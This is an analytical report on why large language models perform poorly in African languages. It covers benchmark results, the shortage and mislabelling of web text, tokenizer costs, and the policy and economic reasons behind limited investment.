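The AfroBench results are well out of date. In late 2025 the project's page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still named GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the leaders. Cost is probably one reason, since Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 to run the full benchmark on each of those two models. *AfrIFact* (2026), which tests fact-checking in African languages, includes the newer GPT-5.2, but to save money its researchers tested that model with only one version of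 the instructions instead of three.

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from *Global PIQA*, where the best closed models did well in 12 of the 16 Sub-Saharan languages, including Lingala. Its everyday questions are closer to the tasks on which GPT-4.1 had already nearly closed the gap, so the results don't show whether the gap has also closed in mathematics or in writing a letter in Lingala.

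Open models are still well behind closed ones, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AfriqueLLM* that the gap is widest in African languages. The results for Gemma 4 31B in *Global PIQA* suggest that this was still true a few months later. The gap matters for developers who can't afford a closed model or who need to keep their users' data on their own computers.

### Questions about African life

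Most of the tests above are translations from English, so they leave out much of what people in Africa would ask about. Afri-MCQA, the benchmark by Tonja and colleagues, has about 7,500 question-answer pairs about pictures of local food, clothing, buildings and other subjects. Native speakers living in the countries concerned wrote about 500 questions for each of 15 languages, in that language and in English, and made audio recordings of them. The version presented at ACL 2026 has 16 languages and about 8,000 questions, according to *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where several of the researchers work.

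One question shows a rack of snacks and asks which Ugandan company makes them. In one version of the test, the model chooses among four answers. In the other, it has to produce the answer itself. These are the results for written questions, in percent:

| Model | Four options, English | Four options, African languages | No options, English | No options, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 76.3 | 37.8 | 38.4 |
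| Gemma 3 27B | 58.8 | 43.6 | 19.8 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2 | 41.5 | 23.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 3B | 50.7 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 2.7 |

Gemini did about as well in the African languages as in English. More than half of its small average drop with four options came from Sesotho, where it scored 65%, compared with 88% in English. In most of the other languages, its score was within about four points of its English score.

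Tonja and colleagues conclude that weak language ability is the main limitation, because switching from English to an African language lowered scores more on the IrokoBench tests than on these questions. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because for these questions the model also saw a picture and was told the country, so it could sometimes choose the right answer without fully understanding the question. Language is clearly a large part of the problem for the open models, since Gemma 3 27B lost almost two-thirds of its correct answers when it had to answer in an African language without answer options. Missing knowledge seems to matter more for Gemini, since the model failed on about 62% of the questions without options even in English.

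GPT-4o mini graded the answers to questions asked without answer options, and it may misjudge answers in African languages. Native speakers checked 50 questions in each of eight languages and found the same general pattern, with Gemini doing slightly better in the African languages than in English.

The differences between models were larger on spoken questions. Without answer options, the open models answered only about 2% to 5% of the questions in African languages correctly. Many of these failures began before the models could use any knowledge of the subject. The two Qwen models identified the spoken language correctly 2% and 4% of the time, below the 7% expected from guessing among 15 languages, while Gemini identified it 96% of the time. When the open models transcribed speech, they made at least 85 errors per 100 words, and sometimes more than 100 because they added words nobody had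 said.

Gemini handled speech much better, though not equally well in every language. On spoken questions with four answer options, it answered 82% correctly in Amharic, compared with 84% when the same people asked in English, and 69% in Twi, compared with 87% in English. The gap in Twi had been only four points on written questions, so testing with those alone would have missed most of the disadvantage for Twi speakers.

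### The languages without a test

All this progress concerns a small group of languages. Africa has about 2,000, and AfroBench-Lite tracks 14 of them. Only 45 of the 517 languages in Sahara have any test besides language identification. Amharic has the most datasets with 11, followed by Yoruba with ten and Hausa with nine. UBC NLP's *SimbaBench Leaderboard* (2025), the largest open speech benchmark for African languages, covers 61.

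These numbers make the coverage of people look worse than it is. Tonja and colleagues estimate that their 15 languages have about 393 million speakers, including second-language speakers. This total includes some people more than once, but a few dozen tests can clearly cover a large share of the continent's population.

A rising average for African languages is not evidence that models are improving in the untested ones. The tested languages are also the ones likely to gain most from a larger training corpus. If every new model improved in Swahili and Hausa but stayed useless in 1,900 smaller languages, the published averages would still rise.

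In *Global PIQA*, even the best models of early 2026 did little better than guessing in Ekpeye and Idoma, which are among the least supported languages with a test. This suggests that models also do poorly in untested languages, though they should do better in some that closely resemble a well-supported one. For example, Azime and colleagues place Nigerian Pidgin in their highest category of readiness, partly because models can transfer so much from English. Pidgin isn't in FLORES-200, and they place every other African language missing from that benchmark in their lowest category.

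## How does scarce text turn into poor performance?

Language models probably do badly in most African languages mainly because they have trained on so little text in those languages. Much of the shortage exists because the web has little such text, but the software that collects and cleans web pages makes it worse. The remaining text then goes through a tokenizer, which often splits African words into more pieces than it does English words.

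### How much text there is

Many pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that only 0.057% of those pages are in an African language. It comes from Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria lab that is building data and models for 40 African languages. The percentage relies on Common Crawl's automatic language labels, which cover only 28 African languages, so it omits pages in all the others. It must also exclude Arabic, which alone would raise the share well above 0.057%.

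Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*FineWeb2*, 2025) built FineWeb-2, a corpus of cleaned web text, from 96 Common Crawl snapshots ending in April 2024. It has about 5 billion documents in over 1,000 languages. Azime and colleagues found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents, compared with 13.3% for Russian. FineWeb-2 leaves out English, so the African share of all cleaned web text would be lower still.

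African languages appear better represented on Wikipedia, but article counts can overstate how much text they have. In June 2025, Azime and colleagues counted 53 African languages among Wikipedia's 341 active language editions. Together, these 53 editions held less than 5% of more than 65 million articles, while German alone had 4.6%. The African total includes the large Egyptian Arabic edition and counts articles of any length, so two lines about a village count as much as a long biography.

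Word counts give a better idea of how much a model can learn from. These are from FineWeb-2, except for English, where EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* gives an estimate for the original FineWeb corpus:

| Language | Words |
|---|---|
| English | 11.5 trillion |
| French | 221 billion |
| Icelandic | 1.7 billion |
| Afrikaans | 1.6 billion |
| Latin | 715 million |
| Swahili | 570 million |
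| Welsh | 523 million |
| Amharic | 240 million |

There are about 20,000 words of English for every word of Swahili. Swahili has at least 71 million speakers but less text than Latin, and a third as much as Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers.

Most African languages have far less text than Swahili. AfirkaLLM combined FineWeb-2 with other open collections, for a total of 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili account for about half of that, while 173 languages have under a million tokens each and together make up about 0.1%. Of those 173, 86 have fewer than 10,000 tokens each, about as much text as a long magazine article.

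### Pages that crawlers miss

A crawler downloads pages from addresses it already knows and follows the links on them. If none of those pages leads to a news site in Sango, the main language of the Central African Republic, the crawler never finds the site.

Before Common Crawl's late-2025 crawl, 85 contributors in 19 countries listed 700 starting web addresses in 34 languages. According to Data Science for Social Impact, the crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains and added 343,000 pages in African languages. Compared with the previous crawl, the number of pages rose 279% in Setswana, 259% in Sango and 160% in Luganda.

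Crawls vary, so some of this growth may have other causes, but increases this large suggest that a lot of African text was already online and nobody had collected it. Better crawling still has limits, because it can't find text that people never put online. The added African-language pages also equal only about 1% of the 28.75 million, so most of what the crawler collected was probably in English, French or other large languages.

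### Pages with the wrong label

After crawling, developers have to sort the pages by language, usually with a small, fast program that looks at short runs of letters and returns the most likely language and a confidence score. If the program has no label for a language, pages in that language are given another language's label or discarded. The AfirkaLLM team gives the examples of a Hausa page labelled as Arabic and a Chichewa forum post labelled as English. A developer who searches for Hausa or Chichewa text won't find either page.

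Other pages end up in an African corpus by mistake. Penedo and colleagues identified languages with GlotLID, which has labels for about 1,880 of them. In tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GlotLID labelled a French page title about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho, an Uzbek page of birthday greetings as Hausa, and the title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans.

Even rare labeling errors can fill a small language's corpus with text in another language. Suppose a crawl has a billion English pages and 10,000 pages in a small language. If the language identification tool mislabels one English page in 10,000 as the small language, it adds 100,000 wrong pages to that language's corpus. Even if the tool also finds every real page, about 91% of the corpus is English.

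Moroccan Arabic appears to be the largest African language in FineWeb-2 after Standard Arabic, with about 2.4 million documents. But native speakers checked a sample of 2,000 and found that fewer than 2% were in Moroccan Arabic. An extra filter raised this to only about 4%. If that rate holds for the whole set, only about 98,000 of the documents are in Moroccan Arabic, and the African share of FineWeb-2 is even smaller than it seems.

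Across several test sets combined, the specialised tool GlotLID had an F1 of 90.6 for African languages and GPT-5 had 66.6. Data Science for Social Impact reports this as a gap of about 24 points between specialised tools and the biggest general-purpose models on CommonLID, which is only one of those test sets, built from web text by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues. On CommonLID alone, GlotLID averaged 68.6 over the languages it covers, compared with 96.5 on the clean sentences of FLORES. The languages differ between the two tests, but the lower score is probably closer to how well the tool sorts crawled web text.

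Even 68.6 may be too high, because the test leaves out text that existing tools can't recognise. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used those tools to choose the pages that volunteers labelled. Some volunteers ran out of pages. CommonLID has 16,455 lines of Hausa but only 55 of Lingala, four of Zulu and two of Nigerian Pidgin.

In many small languages, the tools also recognise scripture more easily than an argument about football, because developers had little besides Bible translations to train them on. FineWeb-2 has a separate set for each language and script, and in 70% of these sets, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on such a set may learn a language's grammar but few of the words that people need at a bank or a phone shop.

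AfirkaLLM kept a page only if two language identification tools, GlotLID and AfroLID, agreed on its language. This reduced a shortlist of 892,000 pages to 109,062, or about 12%. Many of the rejected pages were surely not in an African language. But AfroLID does poorly on web text, so the rule probably also removed a lot of African-language text.

### Filters made for other languages

Quality filters remove spam, menus and gibberish by rejecting pages that repeat the same words too often, have unusually long or short words, or have too few lines ending in punctuation. A limit that works for English can be wrong for other languages. In Zulu, "I love you" is the single word *ngiyakuthanda*, so a limit on average word length that suits English could reject a good Zulu page.

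Penedo and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting each language's filter limits from its own text. They chose the method by training small models in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. Filtering generally improved the models, so dropping the filters would not help. But Swahili was the only language from sub-Saharan Africa, and they did not check whether the method works as well in Wolof or Oromo.

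The confidence score from the language tool also needs a cut-off. Theirs is:

cut-off = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The median and standard deviation come from the scores of all pages with that language's label, and the cut-off always stays between 0.3 and 0.9. For Swahili, a cut-off of about 0.3 produced the best model, even though it removed almost 65% of the pages labelled Swahili. For Arabic and Russian, cut-offs above 0.8 worked best. mC4, an older corpus, required a score of 0.7 in every language. Its scores came from a different tool, so they aren't directly comparable, but a single strict limit can easily remove useful Swahili text.

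A sensible filter can discard real text, as happened with Nigerian Pidgin. To remove mislabelled pages, the researchers required each document in the affected languages to contain at least one word common in that language and rare in others. Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English that its list of such words was very short, and the filter rejected real Pidgin pages. The researchers rescued pages with clues such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng" in their web address, including sports reports from BBC News Pidgin, but a Pidgin blog without such a clue could still be lost.

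### How a tokenizer splits words

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. Before pretraining, developers build a fixed list of tokens, usually by starting with very short pieces and repeatedly joining the pairs that occur together most often in a large sample of text. Common English words quickly become single tokens, but Swahili words are rare in the sample, so many of them remain split into several tokens.

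Here is one sentence in both languages, with an invented but realistic split:

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | I am reading a good book | Ninasoma kitabu kizuri |
| Tokens | I / am / reading / a / good / book | Ni / na / soma / kit / abu / ki / zuri |
| Number of words | 6 | 3 |
| Number of tokens | 6 | 7 |
| Fertility (tokens per word) | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. Swahili's fertility here is more than twice that of English, but the whole sentence needs only one more token because Swahili puts "I am reading" into one word. The cost of a message depends on its total number of tokens.

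*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured fertility in 20 African languages with 11 current and older tokenizers. All 11 split African words into more tokens than they did English words. The table gives each language's fertility as a multiple of English fertility with the same tokenizer. N'Ko is a script used for Bambara and related West African languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
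|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

An Amharic character takes up three bytes, so a tokenizer with few Amharic entries can need several tokens for one short word. Developers can largely fix this by adding more Amharic entries to the token list, as the much lower figures for Llama 4 and Gemma 4 show. None of these four has done so for N'Ko.

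### What extra tokens cost

AI companies charge by the token. Somide calculated the yearly bill for a service that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output. With GPT-5's tokenizer and the prices Somide used, the bill is about $183,000 in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. More tokens also slow down replies and use up the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English but only 14,000 of Amharic.

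These comparisons exaggerate the disadvantage of languages with long words, because Somide assumes that the same content takes the same number of words in every language. By this method, the Swahili sentence above would cost 2.3 times as much as the English one, although it has only one more token. Amharic also packs a lot into one word, so although its speakers clearly pay more with GPT-5's tokenizer, they probably pay less than seven times as much.

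In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B cost about $105 million. Training on the same content would cost $420 million in a language that needs twice as many tokens, and $2.6 billion in one that needs five times as many. They reason that a model compares each token in a text with the others, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons.

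The comparisons do grow that way within a single piece of text, but developers normally cut training text into pieces of a fixed length. Penedo and colleagues, for example, used 2,048 tokens. Twice as many tokens then make twice as many pieces, so the cost roughly doubles. Lundin and colleagues also point out that languages with high fertility rarely have enough text for training to cost as much as they calculate. Their estimate for using a model is more realistic. If a language needs twice as many tokens as English, GPT-4o's price for text that would be a million tokens in English rises from $5 to $10 for input and from $20 to $40 for output.

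### Do more tokens mean more mistakes?

Lundin and colleagues also tested whether models are less accurate in languages with higher fertility. They ran 11 models on the IrokoBench knowledge test, which covers five subjects in 16 African languages. Nine of the models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3, Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Aya 23 35B and Pixtral 12B. The other two, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

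For each model and subject, they fitted a straight line through the languages' results:

accuracy = a + b × fertility

A negative b means that accuracy is lower in languages with more tokens per word. OpenAI has not published o1's tokenizer, so o1 was excluded, leaving ten models and 50 lines. All 50 slopes were negative, and 24 were statistically significant. Twelve remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. The link was strongest in microeconomics and geography and weakest in a set of questions about global facts.

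All 50 slopes are negative, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because every line uses the same languages. A single language with many tokens and low scores therefore tilts all 50 lines downward. The published statistics also imply 17 data points per line, one more than the number of African languages. If the extra point is English or French, it would make the slopes steeper.

The biggest problem is that high fertility and scarce training text usually go together. A language with little text on the web gets few entries in the token list, so its words split into many pieces. The model also has less text to learn from. Lower accuracy could come from either cause or both, and Lundin and colleagues state that their results can't separate them.

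Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between fertility and GPT-4o's average accuracy in 15 African languages. Amharic had by far the highest fertility, but its accuracy of 59% was about average. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits Wolof and Twi words into far fewer pieces, yet the model's accuracy was only 37% in Wolof and 42% in Twi. Somide attributes the scores to the amount of training text but did not measure that amount.

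The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lundin and colleagues' 12 strongest results all came from open-weight models, which were mostly weaker in African languages, and none came from GPT-4o, Gemini or Claude. The studies also differ on fertility itself, since Lundin and colleagues put Amharic in the middle of their range.

The reasoning models are further evidence that fertility doesn't set a fixed limit on accuracy:

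| Model | English | Average of 16 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.6 | 75.6 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0 | 67.1 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.2 | 62.3 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 62.2 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 88.4 | 54.0 | 34.4 |

The gaps for the nine other models ranged from about 25 to 40 points. DeepSeek V3 and R1 have the same tokenizer, so a tokenizer difference can't explain why R1 scored 13 points higher than V3 in African languages but less than two points higher in English. Perhaps working through a question step by step gives a model more chances to make sense of wording it only partly understands.

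The way a tokenizer splits words may still matter. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) describes controlled tests in Amharic and Hausa. Giving Amharic words with the same root a shared token helped a model find names in a text. But whether splitting words more finely helped or hurt depended on the language and the set-up, so lowering fertility alone does not reliably make a model more accurate.

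### Help from related languages

A model can apply what it learned from one language to another, which researchers call transfer. The word for "people" is *abantu* in Zulu, Xhosa, Luganda and Kinyarwanda, and all four languages mark nouns with prefixes that other words in the sentence must match. A model that has learned this pattern from Zulu text needs fewer examples to learn it in Xhosa.

Nigerian Pidgin gains the most from English. Somide found that, in news texts, GPT-5's tokenizer uses only 3% more tokens per word for Pidgin than for English. Most of those tokens already appear in the model's vast English training data, often with the same or a similar meaning.

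Knowledge can also transfer between languages. Very few people write about microeconomics in Luganda, so a model that answers a microeconomics question in Luganda must have learned most of the economics from text in other languages. In tests by Lundin and colleagues, o1 scored 11 points lower in elementary mathematics and 22 points lower in microeconomics when the questions were in African languages instead of English. Numbers look much the same in every language, but to answer microeconomics questions in Luganda, a model must have learned what the Luganda words for "supply" and "demand" mean.

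Language identification tools confuse a small language with a large one more easily when the two are similar. The languages that could gain most from transfer from a larger relative are therefore also likely to have the most pages in the wrong language in their corpora.

### Does more text go with better scores?

Azime and colleagues compared the amount of FineWeb-2 text in 14 African languages with GPT-4o's scores in those languages relative to English. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.85 for topic classification and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, Zulu and Hausa came next, and low-resource languages such as Wolof did worst.

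Both numbers are rough because they come from so few languages. A correlation of 0.64 across 14 languages is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Companies also keep their training data secret, so FineWeb-2 is only a stand-in for what GPT-4o learned from. Mislabelled pages can also make a language appear to have more text than it does.

Amharic and Yoruba do worse in translation than their amount of text would suggest. The cause may be the tokenizer for Amharic and faulty FLORES sentences for Yoruba.

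Luganda and Lingala seem to do better than expected for languages with so little text. The five weakest languages in IrokoBench each have less than 50 million characters of web text, but GPT-4o solved just over half of the mathematics problems in Luganda and Lingala and less than a third in Twi, Wolof and Ewe. Luganda and Lingala are Bantu languages, like Swahili, Zulu and Kinyarwanda, while the other three have no close relative with much text. This looks like transfer from related languages, although the five may also have considerably different amounts of text within the 50 million character limit.

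Languages with more web text also tend to have more labelled data and get more attention from AI companies, so part of the correlation may have little to do with pretraining. AfirkaLLM set out to run a more direct test, which is to train a model on additional text in a language and see whether it improves.

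## Why have African languages attracted so little text and investment?

African languages have little text online partly because schools, governments and newspapers across most of the continent work in English, French or Portuguese. Their speakers are also poorer than most speakers of European languages, which makes them less attractive customers and keeps more of them offline. It's hard to tell how much each factor contributes, because the languages with the strongest official backing also tend to have richer speakers.

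### Schools and governments that use other languages

European colonial governments brought English, French and Portuguese to much of Africa, and most countries kept them for official business after independence. Adebara and colleagues argue that such language policies still limit how well language models work. If a government publishes in English and children learn to write in English, people write little in their first language. Researchers then have little text to turn into datasets, and developers have little to train models on.

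By one count, Ghana recognises ten of its 73 indigenous languages for institutional use, Kenya gives official status to 12 of 61, and Tanzania gives it only to Swahili, out of 118. Recognition often does little to promote writing in these languages, because schools that teach in an indigenous language usually do so only in the early years and alongside a foreign language.

In Senegal, for example, more than 80% of people speak Wolof as a first or second language, but the official language is French, according to Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*. A 1971 decree made Wolof and five others "national languages", and all six have official spelling rules, but schools and government offices kept using French. Experimental classes in the national languages ran from 1977 to 1979, and reform plans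 in 1981 and 1984 recommended more, but these efforts failed for lack of political will, money and planning. Wolof dominates daily conversation, the media and election campaigns, yet generations of Senegalese learned to write only in French.

As a result, even the Wolof text that exists is hard to use. Few people follow the official spelling, so the same word can be spelled several ways on social media. Some people who went to Quranic schools write Wolof in Ajami, an alphabet based on Arabic, mainly for religion and traditional medicine. The Ajami collection that covers the most Senegalese languages has fewer than 70 rows of text for each.

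A new bilingual programme reaches 7,325 elementary schools, about two-thirds of the country's total. It is short of textbooks and trained teachers, and it stops at the end of elementary school. Even if it succeeds, its pupils won't write much Wolof online for years.

Ethiopia, by contrast, was never ruled by a European power apart from an Italian occupation from 1936 to 1941, and Amharic has long been the language of its government. Adebara and colleagues attribute Amharic's lead in number of datasets partly to this status. Ethiopia also has universities that study its languages. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,902 papers on language technology for African languages and found that Addis Ababa University had contributed to 27 and Bahir Dar University to 22. Mbaye and colleagues cite a later count of a similar number of papers that found only 32 on Wolof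 by researchers anywhere.

Official support seems to have helped Amharic, but only up to a point. FineWeb-2 has 240 million words of Amharic, or about four per speaker. Wolof has fewer than 50 million characters of web text, probably under ten million words, which is less than one word per speaker in Senegal. Icelandic has more than 4,000 words per speaker.

### How strong is the evidence on policy?

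Adebara and colleagues observe that the 45 languages with more than one dataset generally either have official status or are spoken by a large part of a country's population, but they did not test the link between policy and data statistically. Their observation doesn't show whether official status or the number of speakers matters. Hausa and Yoruba have only regional recognition in Nigeria but come just behind Amharic in number of datasets, perhaps simply because so many people speak them.

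A comparison within Ethiopia is more informative because national wealth is the same for both languages. Oromo has at least as many first-language speakers there as Amharic, but Ethiopian governments kept it out of schools and most publishing for much of the twentieth century. Joshi and colleagues, who sort languages into six classes by available data, place Oromo one class below Amharic, and Blasi and colleagues list it among the large languages that technology serves worst. This fits the policy explanation well. However, GPT-4o scored about the same in both languages on IrokoBench, so more data does not always make a model more accurate.

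Official status also does little to support a language if the government doesn't act on it. Kinyarwanda is official in Rwanda, where almost everyone speaks it, yet it is in the second-lowest of the six classes. Adelani counts about 14 official African languages in Zimbabwe. A government can easily declare that many languages official, but publishing textbooks and newspapers in all of them costs a lot of money.

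In web text from 2014 to 2019, Dunn found that English and French were more dominant on websites than on Twitter. People apparently use other languages more when they chat than when they publish, which would make sense if they learned formal writing in English or French. This evidence is only indirect, because the comparison covers the whole world and Dunn did not examine the reasons for the difference.

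### Wealth against number of speakers

If companies and researchers followed demand, the number of people who use a language should predict how much work it gets. To test this against an economic explanation, Blasi and colleagues searched a research archive of more than 60,000 papers for the names of languages. They then compared how well a language's number of users and those users' economic output predicted how many papers it had.

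To estimate output, they gave each language a share of its country's gross domestic product (GDP) equal to its share of the population. Nahuatl, for example, has 1.7 million speakers, about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so they assigned it 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. They then scored each statistical model on how well it predicted the number of papers for languages left out when fitting it:

| What the model used | Points below the best model | Standard error |
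|---|---|---|
| Economic output | 0 | 0 |
| Number of users | 69.8 | 13.2 |
| Neither | 437.1 | 46.9 |

Economic output was a better predictor than the number of users. The difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the number of users alone closed 84% of the gap between the model with neither predictor and the best model.

The two measures overlap because a language's total output is its number of speakers multiplied by their average income. The result therefore means that, of two languages with the same number of speakers, the one whose speakers live in a richer country tends to get more papers, not that speaker numbers are irrelevant.

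The method assumes that everyone in a country earns the national average, so it would assign Amharic and Oromo about the same output per speaker and can't explain why one got more attention than the other. Blasi and colleagues also describe their economic finding as preliminary and leave the causes open. Their data date from 2021 or earlier and cover research papers, but companies develop many widely used products without publishing anything.

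A newer test, *TiEBe* (2025), found a similar pattern when it asked models about notable events in different countries. When the questions were in a country's own language, such as Amharic for Ethiopia, the rank correlation between accuracy and GDP was 0.77. Accuracy had little to do with population. The link with GDP was weaker when the questions were in English, which suggests that wealth is related to how well models handle a country's language, not just how well they know its news. But accuracy also rose with years of schooling, which tend to be higher in richer countries, so the test can't separate wealth from education.

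One way wealth could matter is by getting people online. Dunn found a correlation of 0.431 between a country's population and its amount of web text. Adjusting the population for internet access and income per person raised the correlation to 0.573. The adjusted figure explains about a third of the variation in web text, up from about a fifth, so other causes, including language policy, could account for much of the rest.

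### Who pays for research, and what researchers gain

Belay and colleagues found only a weak link between how many people speak an African language and how much researchers study it, with Amharic and Swahili studied most. They attribute this to differences in institutional support, available data and policy.

Much of the money for research on African languages comes from other continents. Belay and colleagues could identify supporters for 412 of the papers. The US National Science Foundation supported 52, Google 47, South Africa's National Research Foundation 42, and the Lacuna Fund, which American and Canadian organisations co-founded, 25. Nigeria's federal government supported two. The figures are incomplete because most papers name no supporter, but they suggest that few African governments give this research much money. Research on a language can therefore depend on whether a foreign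 funder happens to be interested in it.

Researchers also have little career incentive to work on more languages. Adding Hausa to a study of English requires finding data and speakers, but Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages did not get more citations on average. According to Belay and colleagues, many African universities make this worse by rewarding articles in indexed journals, although the field publishes much of its most influential work at conferences. A lecturer in Kano or Kumasi may therefore have to choose between publishing for promotion and reaching an international audience.

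The field has grown despite these obstacles. Belay and colleagues counted 21 papers in 2006 and 287 in 2024, with the sharpest rise after 2019. Weak incentives help explain the field's late start better than its recent growth.

### Counting models and datasets

Research papers miss much of what developers build. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share them. The counts come from archived copies of the site from 2020 to 2025.

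Speaker numbers explained about 30% of the variation in the number of models per language. A language with ten times as many speakers had, on average, only about twice as many models. This calculation covers only the 1,732 languages with at least one model.

Breton, a language of north-western France with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million speakers. By the overall trend, Igbo should have nearly five times as many models. Nigerian Pidgin has ten models for some 85 million speakers, a lower estimate than the 121 million in Adelani's figures. Pidgin is still only about 1.6 standard deviations below the trend, and a shortage of that size is not especially rare because the number of models varies so much between languages.

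Models are also highly concentrated in a few languages. The Gini coefficient was 0.910, close to its maximum of 1, and rose to 0.966 when Occhini and colleagues counted only models made for a single language. Multilingual models make the distribution look more even than it is because one model can list hundreds of languages. English was gaining up to 50,000 models a year, while a group of poorly supported languages that included Wolaytta in Ethiopia and Kwangali in Namibia gained about four each.

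Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by number of models and found that the number falls more steeply after about the 116th place. Up to that point, a language twice as far down the list has a little over half as many models, while beyond it the share is less than a third. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body, and the researchers see it as the boundary between languages with and without institutional support.

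Their own statistical analysis offers only limited support for this, because official or institutional status did not significantly predict the number of models. The strongest predictor was whether the language has a Bible translation, followed by the number of speakers and the amount of text and speech data. A Bible translation gives developers text to work with and usually means the language has a settled spelling.

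The policy explanation can still be right. If official status helps a language by producing text, an analysis that already accounts for text will find little additional effect of status. But the result does suggest that official status without written text has little value for developers.

The number of models listed for a language doesn't measure their quality, because Hugging Face relies on the languages that developers name, and a model listed for Igbo may write it badly. Models can also handle a language well when few are made for it, as is probably true of Nigerian Pidgin because it is so close to English. The ten models listed for Pidgin are evidence of how little effort has gone into it specifically, but much weaker evidence of how well ChatGPT understands it.

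### Small languages with strong institutions

Many European languages with few speakers have unusually many models. They include North Saami and Inari Saami in Finland, and even Latin and Old English, which have no native speakers. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to the European Union's support for minority languages, academic prestige, and old texts that are free of copyright. Official status can't be the whole reason, since Breton also has unusually many models and France's only official language is French.

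Irish and Maltese do have official status in the EU, which publishes its laws in 24 languages. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, tested nine models in all 24 by having them play 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain related words. The score, from 0 to 100, combines how often a model finished a game within the rules with how well it played. These are the results for four of the models:

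| Language | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 54.6 |
| Maltese | 92.0 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 12.3 |
| Irish | 84.9 | 76.3 | 40.5 | 19.3 |

The two commercial models did well in Maltese and Irish despite the tiny amount of public web text in those languages. Each of the seven open-weight models had its worst result among EU languages in either Maltese or Irish. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that equal performance is possible, but not from public web crawls alone. The companies may also have trained on official translations, though they don't disclose their training data. Native speakers checked the translated games in only six languages, which did not include Maltese or Irish, so small differences in score mean little.

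The results are an encouraging sign for Africa of what a company can achieve in a small language. They are weaker evidence that official status is the cause, because Ireland and Malta are also rich, which could also explain the results.

### Rich countries have unserved languages too

Wealth is not the whole explanation, because rich countries also leave most of their own languages unserved. Occhini and colleagues found at least one model for 14.7% of Nigeria's languages, compared with 14% of those in the United States and 6.8% of those in Australia. Among US states, California has the most languages without a model, even though several of the biggest AI companies have their headquarters there.

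However, these percentages count every language equally. Most of the unserved languages in the United States and Australia are Indigenous languages with few speakers, nearly all of whom also speak English. Their communities do lose out, but they make up a small part of each country's population. The languages with over a million speakers and far fewer models than the trend predicts are spoken mainly in Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. The divide between rich and poor countries is therefore much clearer when we count people instead of languages.

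Wu Chinese is harder to explain by economics. It has about 80 million speakers in and around Shanghai, one of the richest parts of China, but only ten models, the same number as Nigerian Pidgin. Chinese schools teach Mandarin, and Wu speakers mostly write in standard Chinese, much as Wolof speakers write in French. Occhini and colleagues see a wider preference among developers for standard or prestigious varieties.

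Moroccan Arabic has the same problem. More than 90% of Moroccans speak it, and Occhini and colleagues judge that the country has the income and internet access to support language technology. But Moroccans do most of their formal writing in Modern Standard Arabic or French, and higher incomes alone would not give them a reason to change.

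## What does weak support cost the people who speak these languages?

The best-measured cost is wrong answers. On medical exam questions, leading models of 2025 made up to almost four times as many errors in Wolof as in English, and some small models became useless in several African languages. The studies stop at the answers, however, so any harm to patients, farmers or pupils is an inference. The evidence for other costs varies:

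| Possible cost | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wrong medical answers | Measured in tests, with harm to patients inferred |
| Bad farming or school advice | Inferred |
| Fewer people using AI | Estimated from a comparison of countries |
| Extra work for users | Measured through users' own reports |
| Exclusion from voice services | Recognition errors measured, exclusion inferred |
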